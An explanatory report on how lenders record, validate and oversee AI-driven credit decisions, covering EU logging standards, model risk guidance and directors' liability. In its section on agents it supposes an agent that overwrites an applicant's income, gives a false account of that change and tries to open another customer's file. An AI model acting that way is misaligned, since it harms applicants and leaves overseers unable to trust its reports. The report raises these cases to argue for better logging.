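Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. If a company follows a harmonised standard, meaning one cited in the EU's Official Journal, its system is presumed to meet the Act's corresponding requirements. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. In response, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. A year later, only a standard on quality management was ready.

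The two logging standards are still drafts. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical specification and CEN's prEN 18229-1 connects it to the Act. By June 2026, the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, in *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), listed both as under development in July. CEN plans to publish its standard at the end of May 2027, which would leave firms about six months before the rules for credit scoring apply.

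An earlier version of the international standard, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), groups the events that should trigger a log entry by whether they come from normal operation (such as software errors and user requests), automated monitoring (such as signs of bias) or human oversight. According to its introduction, developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running. Any field they add then will still be missing from the records of earlier decisions. A lender could find such gaps early by having staff try to answer a mock complaint from the record in the system's first week.

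The European draft has two details that would help people like our applicant. It defines an event to include an expected change that doesn't happen, so a log could show that a planned review never took place. It also requires logs to be kept longer if the harm is irreversible, until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. The draft counts economic interference with fundamental rights as harm even if the person is unaware of it, which could include discrimination discovered years later. But the provider has to judge whether the harm is irreversible, and it might well decide that the harm to someone who can apply again is not.

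### Evidence in several companies' hands

If our lender rents its software, the fields in the sample record could start out in five places:

| Company | What it may hold about the refusal |
|---|---|
| Lender (deployer) | Application, threshold, reviewer's action and reasons, letter |
| Lending-software vendor | Scoring model version, configuration, conversion table, screen that the reviewer saw |
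| Cloud host | Times of requests, records of who opened which file |
| Language-model provider | Exact model version, any instructions or filters of its own |
| Credit agency | The credit file as it stood on 3 March |

According to Jankov and Piernot, firms' logs of outside AI services often omit the prompt, the retrieved documents and the later processing. Control over fine-tuning, configuration and updates may be split between companies, or may not belong exclusively to any one of them.

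Even if every company keeps its part of the record, someone has to match the parts, and each company will probably number its requests differently. If the lender sends its own decision number with each request and saves the number that comes back, staff can match the entries in minutes. Otherwise they have to search by time, which won't work well if the cloud host handled 50 similar requests in the same minute. The lender needs to arrange the exchange of numbers, and access to the suppliers' logs, in the contract.

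A supplier's certificate can't replace the lender's own record. Devin argues that certificates and audit rights help a firm govern a system but don't establish why the firm relied on a particular output. Devin also infers that many firms using the same supplier could share the same gap in their evidence. A single fault could then leave all of them unable to defend similar decisions at once. In lending, thousands of refused applicants could ask for an explanation that none of their lenders could give.

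### What an agent adds

An agent can settle the outcome before the reviewer sees anything. Suppose that agents had handled application 4471 and that the applicant's real income was $4,200:

| Step | Who acted, and under what permission | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent A, may contact applicants | Asked for a payslip | Payslip arrived |
| 2 | Agent B, working for A, may read documents | Read the payslip | Returned "$2,400" |
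| 3 | Agent A, may correct income figures | Changed the application form | $4,200 became $2,400 |
| 4 | Agent A, may run the scoring model | Requested a score | 520 |
| 5 | Employee 208, may approve or refuse | Confirmed the refusal | Lender sent the letter |

If the lender had recorded only steps 4 and 5, a replay would confirm the score, because version 3.2 gives 520 for an income of $2,400. Step 3 shows that an agent overwrote the applicant's figure, and step 2 shows where the wrong figure came from. These steps are tool calls, in which an agent sends a request to another program, and the log must include both the request and the response.

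The log also needs to record the permissions in force that day. Agent B worked for Agent A, which worked for the lending team. Without a record of that chain, investigators can't tell who authorised B to read the payslip or whether A was allowed to pass the job on. The log should include blocked attempts too. If Agent A had tried to open another customer's file, the failed attempt would be a useful warning even though it did no damage.

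RGP recommends that firms log each agent's activity in detail and have a reliable way to undo its actions. Undoing an action also depends on the log, because staff can restore the $4,200 only if the software saved it before the change.

Agents often write out their reasoning, but a lender still needs this record because that reasoning can be wrong. Agent A could write that it had "corrected the income to match the payslip", which would sound reasonable but be false. Devin wants firms to back up such reasoning with evidence about the decision itself, which here would be a copy of the payslip.

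### Storage, privacy and the reviewers

Storing the records is cheap. If the lender handles 10,000 applications a month and keeps five megabytes for each, it will have about 1,250 gigabytes after 25 months. At a monthly price of two cents a gigabyte, storing that much costs $25 a month. Connecting the systems takes far more money and engineers' time. According to the international draft, logging also adds complexity and can reduce a system's performance.

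Devin argues that keeping evidence from the start generally costs less than reconstructing a decision under legal or regulatory pressure, but gives no figures. For less important decisions made in large numbers, Devin would accept records of the rules, thresholds and exceptions, plus a sample of cases that the firm can reconstruct in full. Devin lists credit among the decisions that need stronger evidence, and a sample wouldn't be enough for refused loans. In our earlier example, the lender refused up to 3,000 people a month and 90 appealed. If it kept full records for a random 200 of those refused, it would have them for only about six of the 90 who appealed.

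The GDPR gives the lender a reason to keep less, because it requires firms to hold only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. Twelve months of bank statements can reveal an applicant's illnesses, religion and debts to relatives, and a refused applicant never became a customer. Removing the name from the record would protect the applicant but make the record hard to find if the applicant complained. A better arrangement is to store names separately, restrict access to them, and delete data in stages. The lender could keep the full statements while a complaint is likely, then keep only the pages and figures it used to make its decision. If someone complains, the lender should pause the deletion.

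Deletion can conflict with a tamper-evident log, because removing an entry breaks the chain of hashes. The lender can avoid this by keeping the documents outside the log and putting only their hashes in it. It can then delete a bank statement without breaking the chain, though it may have to treat the remaining hash as personal data.

The record also shows how the reviewer worked. To show that employee 208 looked beyond the score, the lender has to log which files the employee opened and when. A manager could use the same log to rank staff by speed. Reviewers who know this may open every document without reading it, or stay close to the score because nobody gets into trouble for agreeing with it. In Germany, a works council generally has a say before an employer introduces software that can monitor staff.

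The applicant doesn't necessarily see the reviewer's name. In a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, the EU's Court of Justice held that people can learn when and why a bank's staff looked at their data, but not normally which employees did so. The lender can apply a similar limit internally by showing managers figures for the whole team and opening one reviewer's log only for a complaint or a quality check. That makes it harder to measure how many errors each reviewer catches, but the lender can still test the team with planted files.

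## What financial supervisors expect inside the firm

A complete record of application 4471 would show that version 3.2 of the model produced the 520, but not whether the lender should have been using that version. Financial supervisors care more about the second question, and they expect firms to answer it through model risk management. Explainability then serves as an internal control, because people at the firm have to understand a model well enough to approve it, criticise it and notice when it stops working.

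The best-known guidance is SR 11-7, which the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011 and replaced in April 2026. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues compared it with guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the UK, and found much the same stages in all of them.

### One model, stage by stage

Suppose our lender is a bank and version 3.2 consists of gradient-boosted trees. The bank first enters version 3.2 in an inventory of all the models it uses or is developing. The Financial Stability Board's June draft suggests recording each model's purpose, approved and prohibited uses, data sources and known limits, as well as who is responsible for it. Some large banks keep the inventory in dedicated software, while others that use less AI keep it in spreadsheets.

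Firms can list an opaque model as easily as any other, but deciding what counts as a model is harder. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, excludes from its definition simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A rule that refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income may stay off the list, although it could refuse as many people as the scoring model does.

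Next, the bank rates the model's risk. It usually considers how much depends on the model, how complex it is, how uncertain its inputs and assumptions are, and how it could affect customers. The bank checks models with higher risk ratings more often and more thoroughly. Our lender might validate an ordinary scorecard every three years but validate a boosted-tree model annually, even if both do the same job.

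Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that the models that are hardest to explain tend to get the highest ratings, and so face the heaviest demands for explanation. This makes sense as a way to allocate attention, since a supervisor wants the most scrutiny where a firm understands least. But if a bank's validators can't explain a model when asked every three years, asking them every year won't help. The system also gives the bank a reason to rate opaque models too low.

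The first difficulty is documentation, which under the guidelines should cover a model's theory, assumptions, logic and limitations. The developers of version 3.2 can describe their data, settings and tests, but the model's logic consists of hundreds of small trees, and printing them all would not help a reader understand it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a theory that people can follow only about seven rules at once.

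The model runs into serious difficulty at validation, when the bank checks whether it works and where it fails. One part of validation, outcomes analysis, compares predictions with what happened, and it works well for opaque models. If the model gave 1,000 approved borrowers a 15% chance of default and 230 of them defaulted, the validator can tell that something is wrong without examining the model's decision trees. But the model gave our applicant a 22% chance of default, and the bank refuses nearly everyone with an estimate that high, so it has few outcomes to check for such applicants.

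For refused applicants, the bank therefore depends more on the other main part of validation, conceptual soundness, which means judging whether the model's design and assumptions make sense. With a scorecard, a validator can go down the table and ask why ten years at one address earns more points than five. Boosted trees have no such table, so the validator can instead take one applicant, vary the length of their credit history from one year to twenty and plot the score. If the curve turns down after twelve years, the validator can ask the developers why. But the validator will find only the oddities they think to look for, and a model with 300 inputs has 44,850 pairs that might interact.

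Validation also relies on what SR 26-2 calls "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to stay objective and the standing to get changes made. Fewer people can do this when a model is complex. An experienced loan officer can object to a line in a scorecard, but few people outside the development team could find a fault in version 3.2. Under SR 11-7, staff who used a model were also supposed to be able to question its assumptions when the results made no sense. With AI, strange results are a less reliable sign of a problem. Dutch supervisors cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues noted that a model can produce counterintuitive results that turn out to be better estimates than a traditional model's.

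Once the model is running, the bank monitors it. A common measure is the population stability index, which compares the share of applicants in each score band when the developers built the model (*e*) with the share now (*a*). It adds up (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*) across the bands:

| Score | When built | Now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 500 | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| 500–579 | 10% | 15% | 0.020 |
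| 580–659 | 40% | 35% | 0.007 |
| 660 or more | 30% | 25% | 0.009 |

The total is 0.047, and by a common rule of thumb anything below 0.1 counts as stable. Yet the share of applicants below the threshold of 580 has risen from 30% to 40%, which at our lender means 1,000 more people a month. Staff can compute the same index for each input and might find that incomes have fallen. With a scorecard, they could then work out how many points the average applicant lost as a result. With boosted trees, the effect of a lower income depends on the rest of the applicant's file, so they would have to run more tests.

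The last stage is change control, which requires someone to test and approve each new version before it goes live. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what counts as a change to an AI model, and some models update themselves as new data arrive. Our lender could set its own rule, such as running 1,000 old applications through every update and sending the model back to validation if more than five decisions change. The lender could apply this rule without understanding the model, but a supplier that hosts the model would have to announce its updates.

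Suppliers complicate most of these stages, and the guidelines differ on what to do when a supplier won't reveal how its model works. SR 11-7 let banks rely more on sensitivity analysis and on comparisons with other models. Japan's principles allow validation based on the best information available. In the United Arab Emirates, a firm that doesn't fully understand a supplier's model must treat it as unfit for purpose, which would rule out every rented language model if applied literally.

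### Strict readings and waivers

Most of these guidelines never mention explainability. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that the guidelines still require it implicitly, because nobody can document a model's logic, judge its soundness or question its assumptions without some account of how it works. A supervisor who enforced this strictly would probably exclude deep neural networks, because nobody can conclusively attribute their outputs to particular combinations of inputs.

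The paper, which gives its authors' personal views, argues that a ban would go too far because it could stop banks and insurers from using models that manage risk and serve customers better. It proposes instead that developers justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones in a range of quite different scenarios. If the complex model is unambiguously and significantly better, a supervisor could let the firm use it even though it falls short of the normal standard of explainability. The shortfall would have to be limited, the supervisor would take account of how risky the use is, and the firm would have to add safeguards.

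Supervisors often call such safeguards compensating controls. They include repeated testing for stability, closer monitoring of outputs, better data management, human oversight, and "circuit breakers" that automatically halt a model in extreme situations. If a faulty model could seriously harm the firm or its customers, the firm should also be ready to quickly stop using it.

These controls catch different failures, and some are easy to overrate. Stability tests show whether a model treats similar cases alike, so a model that consistently marks down people who have just moved house will pass. A circuit breaker would trip if refusals doubled overnight, but probably not if they rose gradually over two years.

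Human oversight appears in nearly every list of safeguards, but it is badly suited to making up for a lack of explanation, because a reviewer needs information to overrule a score and an opaque model provides very little. Our reviewer can still phone an employer, which doesn't require understanding the score of 520. A bank that lists human oversight as a safeguard should be able to show that its reviewers make independent checks like this.

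The most convincing compensating control in the paper works without anyone understanding the model. Some banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses, and a model that underestimates risk lets them hold too little. International rules limit this with an output floor, which stops a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. If the standard method gives $1 billion and the bank's model gives $600 million, the floor raises the bank's total to $725 million. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a stricter floor for complex AI models. They give no number, but a floor of 85%, for example, would raise the total to $850 million. If the bank must hold 8% of that total as capital, using its own model lowers its capital requirement by $12 million, compared with $32 million if there were no floor.

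A lender could do something similar for its customers by keeping its old scorecard running alongside the new model. If the model refused someone whom the scorecard would have approved, the refusal would stand only if a member of staff found a reason for it in the file. This would lose some of the new model's accuracy but limit the harm from errors that nobody can explain.

The waiver's weak point is its condition that the shortfall in explainability be "limited". In the same paper, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that current methods lack an accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. Two supervisors could disagree about how large the same model's shortfall is and have no test to settle the matter. Waivers would therefore depend heavily on the skill of individual supervisors, who will not be easy to train, according to the paper.

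### What the new American guidance leaves out

SR 26-2 makes opaque models easier to validate. It says that evaluating a model's theoretical construction may matter for some models, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. A validator of version 3.2 could rely on plots and comparisons without following the trees. This concession is realistic, but benchmarking mainly shows that two models agree, and both may have learned from the same flawed data.

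In other respects, the guidance is less demanding than readers of SR 11-7 might expect. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, which our lender almost certainly doesn't have. The quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on where the validators work in the organisation. In an urgent case, a bank may use a model before finishing validation if it gives more attention to the model's limitations and adds suitable controls, such as limits on its use.

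SR 26-2 also narrows the definition of model risk to the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. SR 11-7's definition covered adverse consequences more broadly, including damage to a bank's reputation. A bank that wrongly refuses a creditworthy applicant loses only a little interest income, so if it measured risk by the new definition alone, it would have little reason to look for such mistakes.

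Examiners also cannot enforce the guidance, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. The agencies can still act if poor model management breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice. SR 11-7 was also formally just guidance, but many banks treated it as a rule. The strongest legal pressure on American lenders to explain a model now comes from the refusal notice, which Regulation B requires of lenders of every size.

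The guidance's largest omission, stated in a footnote, is generative AI and AI agents, which the Federal Reserve and the other agencies describe as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to rely on their general risk management for these instead. In our example, the guidance covers this kind of scoring model but not the language model that summarises the applicant's file for the reviewer. Yet a summary that leaves out half the applicant's income could do as much harm as a bad score.

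Guidance would probably help banks most with AI systems that write summaries or chat, because banks have the least experience with them. The argument for waiting is that much of model validation relies on comparing a number with a later outcome, and applying the same methods to summaries and chat might add a lot of paperwork without making the systems much safer.

### Canada, Britain, Singapore and the insurers

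Other authorities have made different choices:

| Authority | Document | AI it covers | Position on explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| US banking agencies | SR 26-2, April 2026 | Everything except generative AI and agents | Interpretability measures and benchmarks may replace a theoretical assessment |
| Canada's OSFI | Guideline E-23, from May 2027 | AI and machine learning models | Under the 2023 draft, validators make sure that stakeholders can understand the model |
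| UK's Prudential Regulation Authority | Model risk principles, since May 2024 | All models at banks with approval to model their own capital | A lack of it makes a model more complex |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore | Ethics principles of 2018; AI guidelines proposed in November 2025 | All AI, including generative AI and agents | Customers should be able to ask about decisions and appeal |
| International insurance supervisors | Application paper, July 2025 | Insurers' AI systems | Simpler models, or extra controls if explanations fall short |

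Canada's guideline differs most from the American one. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) applies it to insurers and trust companies as well as banks, and it explicitly covers AI. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the 2023 draft for an overarching requirement that firms be able to explain how an AI model arrived at an outcome. A bank that operates in Toronto and New York could therefore have to validate a language model for OSFI even though the American guidance doesn't cover it.

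Singapore has paid more attention to the customer. Under its 2018 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, firms should give people a way to inquire about AI-driven decisions, appeal against them and have them reviewed. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that model risk guidelines elsewhere don't explicitly cover a firm's responsibility to customers, and think they should. The guidelines Singapore proposed in 2025 would also have every financial institution keep an inventory of its AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it.

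The insurance supervisors' paper sets out the fullest range of options. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' summary, insurers should be able to explain outcomes meaningfully, especially when AI has a material effect on customers or on the insurer's solvency. They could use only simple models, or use complex ones only to challenge and fine-tune traditional ones. They could also allow a complex model only if it is used with tools such as Shapley values, while recognising those tools' limits. If the risks are high or the tools aren't good enough, they could consider a simpler model or, for very complex systems, extra controls and human oversight.

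Using a complex model as a challenger deserves more attention than it gets. Our lender could use its scorecard to make decisions, run boosted trees alongside it, and have a person review the file when the two disagree. The applicant would get reasons from a model that people can read, and the lender would still benefit from some of the patterns the complex model finds in the data.

### The manager who answers for the model

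In the UK, supervisors can also take action against individuals. Under the senior managers regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If a bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager, but it has to show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The model risk principles require a bank to make a senior manager responsible for its framework for managing models, but the head of lending is still responsible for how the lending team uses version 3.2.

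A manager can take reasonable steps without reading the code. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over the bank's disastrous move to a new IT system in 2018. It found that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to ensure TSB managed its main supplier properly, and the bank hadn't obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready. The case wasn't about AI, but a manager who rents a scoring model and accepts the supplier's assurances without testing them would be in a similar position.

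A manager could defend their handling of an opaque model by showing that validators had tested it, the bank had limited its use because of the test results, and someone had investigated when refusals rose. The defence would be much weaker if the manager had approved the model without asking what validators couldn't explain.

Singapore, Australia and Ireland also have rules or guidelines on individual accountability. These measures make it harder for everyone at a firm to assume that somebody else understood the model. They could also encourage managers to collect paperwork to protect themselves, and a signed validation report doesn't prove that anyone read it.

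### Twelve practices from the Financial Stability Board

The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes the FSB's 2026 work as its first move from assessing what AI means for financial stability to giving operational guidance. The guidance consists of 12 voluntary practices, four on firm-wide governance and eight on managing each use of AI from selection to monitoring.

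The June draft assigns model checking to "three lines of defence". At our lender, the lending team would assess what version 3.2 is for and what could go wrong. A separate risk function would then make its own assessment, which would cover explainability, and internal audit would check whether both had done their jobs. Under the draft, it is essential that the people who test and audit AI be independent of those who develop it, which is firmer than the American wording on validation.

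Under the draft's practice on explainability, firms should know how well they can explain each kind of AI they use. Where it is suitable and practical, they should choose systems that are easier to explain or think about adding compensating controls. Under the practice on human oversight, how much oversight a system needs depends on its materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. Together, the two practices come close to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' waiver, but firms don't have to prove that the opaque model performs better. A bank could adopt an opaque model because its supplier offers nothing else, add a reviewer and still follow both practices.

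For generative AI, the draft recommends tracking prompt versions, being able to restore an earlier configuration, and logging the model's reasoning text to help explain outputs. The first two are sound controls, but logging the reasoning text is a weaker one because that text often omits factors that influenced the answer. Where a supplier controls the versions and limits the bank's access to them, the draft calls for contracts that guarantee timely information, along with compensating controls.

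The final version, from October, kept the 12 practices. According to DIGIT's summary, firms should understand how their AI produces outcomes, favour explainable models where appropriate and add controls where transparency is limited, which is much the same advice as in June. DIGIT says the revisions covered agents, documentation, transparency and third-party risks. The clearest change is to human oversight, where the FSB strengthened its advice on agents. Reuters reports that the FSB was responding to feedback, financial firms' growing interest in agents and the distinct risks that agents bring.

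The practices are voluntary, but firms may not feel free to ignore them. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) expects them to influence supervisors and advises financial institutions to compare their governance with the list. An examiner who needs a benchmark for language models might well use this list, because SR 26-2 does not provide one.

Even a bank that followed all 12 practices could miss a risk that only supervisors are in a position to see. The Asian Banker notes the draft's warning that shared models and data, and reliance on a few suppliers, could push institutions towards the same behaviour and make a downturn worse. If 50 lenders rent the same scoring model, each may validate it carefully and find its error rate acceptable, but an applicant wrongly refused by one lender may then be refused by all 50.

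### How much to ask of low-risk AI

Under the FSB's draft, lower-risk uses of AI may need only some of the 12 practices, or modified versions of them. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) welcomed the consultation and the FSB's leadership on the subject.

Validating AI uses in proportion to their risk could save a bank a lot of work. Suppose a bank has 400 uses of AI and spends 200 hours validating each one. That takes 80,000 hours, about a year's work for 47 people, and much of it would go on tools that summarise meetings. If the bank instead spent 200 hours on each of the 40 riskiest uses and five on each of the others, it would need fewer than 10,000 hours, or about six people, who might also validate the riskiest uses better.

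The Institute of International Finance, which represents large financial firms, adds that a bank also takes a risk by not adopting AI, and welcomes the FSB's recognition of this. A bank that rejects a fraud detector because nobody can explain it may leave customers exposed to more fraud. For uses like this, good monitoring could well matter more than a good explanation.

American regulators seem receptive. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI, according to *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026). She also chairs the FSB committee to which GFMA addressed its letter.

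Finance Watch, a public-interest group in Brussels, takes the opposing view that systems nobody can explain defeat accountability. Financial regulation depends on firms being able to justify what they do. If a supervisor asks why a bank refused thousands of people and the bank can only answer that the model performed well in tests, the supervisor has no conduct to judge. A fine would punish the bank without showing what it should have done differently. Compensating controls don't fully meet this objection, because they limit the damage from a decision without justifying it.

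This argument goes too far if it is applied to all opaque AI. Nobody needs a justification for how a tool drafts meeting notes, and a bank can justify freezing a payment for an hour on the grounds that the model is usually right and a person will check. The argument is much stronger for refusals, because the customer suffers the consequences of a mistake and may never learn of it.

Proportionality can allow for that difference only if firms rate each use of AI by the harm it could do to customers as well as to the firm. SR 26-2 bases a model's materiality on its purpose and its exposure, which a bank can measure by the size of a portfolio. A model that refuses small loans could rank low on both. Our lender might class it as low-risk and give it five hours of validation, although it turns away 3,000 people a month.

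## What boards and business customers ask for

Our lender's directors could insist on a higher rating for the model if they knew about the 3,000 people. They are ultimately responsible for how the lender uses its models, but they may meet only eight times a year and get nearly all their information from managers. The lender relies on its software suppliers for information in much the same way. Both the directors and the lender need to know what to ask for and how to judge the answers.

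### What directors can understand

Central bankers and directors' institutes describe what they expect of boards in fairly modest terms. Gabriel Makhlouf, the governor of the Central Bank of Ireland, said at a book launch in Dublin on 8 October 2026 that directors should know AI well enough to assess its benefits and limits (EconoTimes, *Irish Central Bank Governor Urges Clear Accountability as Banks Weigh AI*, 2026). He also wanted boards to be ready to challenge management, and said clearly defined individual roles can help people accept responsibility and raise concerns. Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen (2025) similarly say in *Implementing AI Governance*, a guide from the US directors' institute NACD, that AI requires competence in areas that affect the board's oversight.

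Even the lender's validators can't follow version 3.2's decision trees, and directors don't need to. A director can see without any statistics that "we validated the model" is much weaker reassurance about refused applicants than about accepted ones, because the lender never sees whether refused applicants would have repaid. A director can also ask what would make the lender stop using the model, and the board learns something important if the head of lending has no answer.

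Company law divides the work in a similar way. Delaware, the legal home of most large US companies, protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and carefully chosen experts. The board can leave the calculations to the validators, but it should still find out whether the calculations were done and what the validators couldn't explain.

### When a Delaware director is liable

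Shareholders who sue Delaware directors for poor oversight usually bring a Caremark claim, named after a 1996 decision. Under Caremark, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up and monitor a system for overseeing the company's main legal and compliance risks. A claim can allege that the board had no such system, or that it had one and consciously ignored warnings, known as red flags. Credit decisions are among a lender's most central risks, and Bafus, Bell and Grasso write in *AI in the Boardroom* that directors' duties apply particularly where AI is "mission-critical".

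These claims rarely succeed. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) quotes the judge in the original case, who called the theory "possibly the most difficult" in corporation law. It also describes a shareholder suit against Boeing's directors over two 737 MAX crashes, which got past the first stage and ended in 2021 with one of the largest settlements of its kind. Boeing responded to the crashes by setting up a safety committee of independent directors, and managers presented safety risks at every board meeting. Shareholders sued again after a door plug blew out of a Boeing jet in January 2024, and the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claims on 13 August 2026.

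Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm, explains that even gross negligence isn't enough. The directors must have known that they were failing in their duty. A red flag must also be similar enough to the harm that followed, and Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) adds that it must clearly signal illegality or impending damage to the company. If our lender were a Delaware corporation, these tests might apply as follows:

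| What the directors received | Would it be a red flag? |
|---|---|
| A slide that lists "AI explainability" among 12 emerging risks | No, it is too general |
| A forecast that version 3.2 will approve too many bad loans | Probably not, because this is mainly a business risk |
| A chart showing that refusals of people under 25 have doubled | Possibly, if a discrimination case followed |
| An audit memo saying that thousands of refusal letters gave false reasons | Yes, because it describes breaches of Regulation B |

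Even with the audit memo, shareholders would have to show that the directors consciously did nothing and that the false letters cost the company money, for instance through a penalty. They sue on the company's behalf, so they normally have to first ask the board to bring the case or show that asking would be futile. Minutes can help either side, because shareholders often build these cases from internal documents, as Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026) point out in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*.

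A board that receives no reports is in a worse position than one that receives detailed reports, though some directors might conclude the opposite. The Boeing shareholders argued that nearly every update about manufacturing risks was a red flag the board had ignored, but the court refused to treat thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty. In the case of Teligent, a failed drug maker, a claim of "utter failure" to set up board-level monitoring survived an attempt to dismiss it, according to Mondaq. The company itself was suing after its bankruptcy, so it did not have to ask the board first.

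The closest case to our lender's is probably one about Regions Bank. According to the law firm Reed Smith, a court let a shareholder proceed with a claim that directors had ignored red flags about overdraft fees that led to a $191 million settlement with the CFPB. The ruling shows that harm to many retail customers can become a board matter once it costs the company enough, though it doesn't mean that the directors are liable.

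No court seems to have settled how any of this applies to AI. In May, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reported that no Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about failures to oversee AI risk, and Law360's *Operational AI Washing* found no final decision in June either. But shareholders have been filing cases. The D&O Diary (2026) describes a June suit against Microsoft's directors and a similar April suit against Adobe's. Law360 covers two more in *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* and *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*.

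All four suits are mainly about material that the companies allegedly used without permission to train AI. A ruling in one of them could clarify what counts as a red flag about AI, but it wouldn't establish how closely a board should watch decisions about individuals.

### A different standard in Britain

British directors can be liable for ordinary negligence. The Companies Act 2006 requires them to exercise the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person with the general knowledge and experience expected in their role. Directors who know more must use that knowledge, so a former data scientist on our lender's board would face a higher standard than the other directors.

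The best guide to what a court might ask is a case about Barings, the bank that collapsed in 1995 after a trader in Singapore hid losses of more than £800 million. In 1999 the High Court disqualified three former executives from being company directors. One had been responsible for the trader's business without properly understanding how it made its reported profits. The judge held that directors have a continuing duty to know enough about the company's business to do their job and to supervise the work they delegate.

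An opaque model could put directors in a similar position if it performed much better than anyone could explain. Most boards would ask about a sudden rise in defaults but might not ask about a sudden fall, even though a faulty data feed could cause either.

British shareholders need a court's permission to sue on the company's behalf, and few try. The liquidator of a failed firm is more likely to sue, and the government can seek to disqualify directors, as it did with those at Barings. British courts don't seem to have ruled on directors' oversight of AI either.

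Directors in both places owe these duties mainly to the company, so our applicant can't use them to sue the board over a refused loan. A lender could also wrongly refuse hundreds of people without losing enough money for anyone else to sue.

### What investors and the White House want to see

Investors can vote against directors without proving anything in court. *Board Fiduciary Duty in the AI Era* summarises the 2026 guidelines of Glass Lewis, which advises many investors on how to vote. If poor oversight of AI has caused material harm, Glass Lewis may recommend voting against the directors responsible. It also wants companies that develop or use AI to disclose how the board oversees it and how directors learn about it. In December 2025, a committee that advises the US Securities and Exchange Commission on investors' interests recommended requiring companies to disclose how their boards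 oversee AI, but the recommendation isn't binding.

A company can meet most of these requests by describing its structure. Our lender could write that its risk committee oversees AI and that all directors attended a half-day course, but so could a competitor whose committee never reviews a refused application. Directors face the threat of a vote against them only after material harm, which for investors usually means a large loss.

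The White House has also asked for board oversight, but from companies that develop AI. Six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that each company should have internal controls on its most advanced models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them and makes sure problems are fixed. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and to aim for a committee meeting by 31 January 2027, with no deadline for the auditors to finish.

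This affects our lender only if it rents a language model from one of the six, and the accord is about dangers such as hacking and biological weapons rather than misleading summaries of loan files. But the lender could copy the accord's requirement that auditors report to directors, so that the board doesn't rely only on managers to learn whether the managers' own controls work.

### A page of figures

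Here is a monthly page that our lender's board could use:

| Measure | This month | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Types of consequential decision | 7 | Loan refusals, credit limit cuts, fraud blocks and four others |
| Types with a named owner | 6 | Nobody owns credit limit cuts |
| Overrides of scores below 580 | 60 of 3,000 | Reviewers approved these applicants |
| Appeals against refusals | 90 of 2,940 | 27 succeeded |
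| Wrong refusals found in a random sample | 4 of 200 | Three involved misread payslips |
| Sampled decisions that staff could reconstruct | 51 of 60 | Six lacked the supplier's model version and three lacked the reviewer's reasons |
| Failures still unexplained after 30 days | 2 of 5 | One is a week in which refusals rose by a third |

The page starts with an inventory because a board can't oversee decisions it doesn't know about. In a playbook for directors, EqualAI (2026) also recommends starting with an assessment of where the company uses AI. Our lender should list decisions as well as models, so that the board also sees refusals made under simple rules that don't count as models.

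A named owner is useful only if that person can change something. Directors could check by picking one decision each quarter and asking its owner to explain it from the record. If the owner needs the supplier to explain it, the board has found a gap in the owner's knowledge.

Override and appeal counts are more informative alongside the random sample. Four errors in the 200 sampled files suggest that about 2% of refusals are wrong, or 59 a month. If all 27 successful appeals corrected mistakes, more than 30 other wrong refusals went uncorrected that month. The estimate is rough, since the sample is compatible with about 16 to 148 wrong refusals a month, and some appeals succeed because the applicant supplies new facts. But directors who saw only the appeals might think that they were correcting the system's mistakes. Managers can also reduce appeals by making the form harder to find, which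 wouldn't affect the sample.

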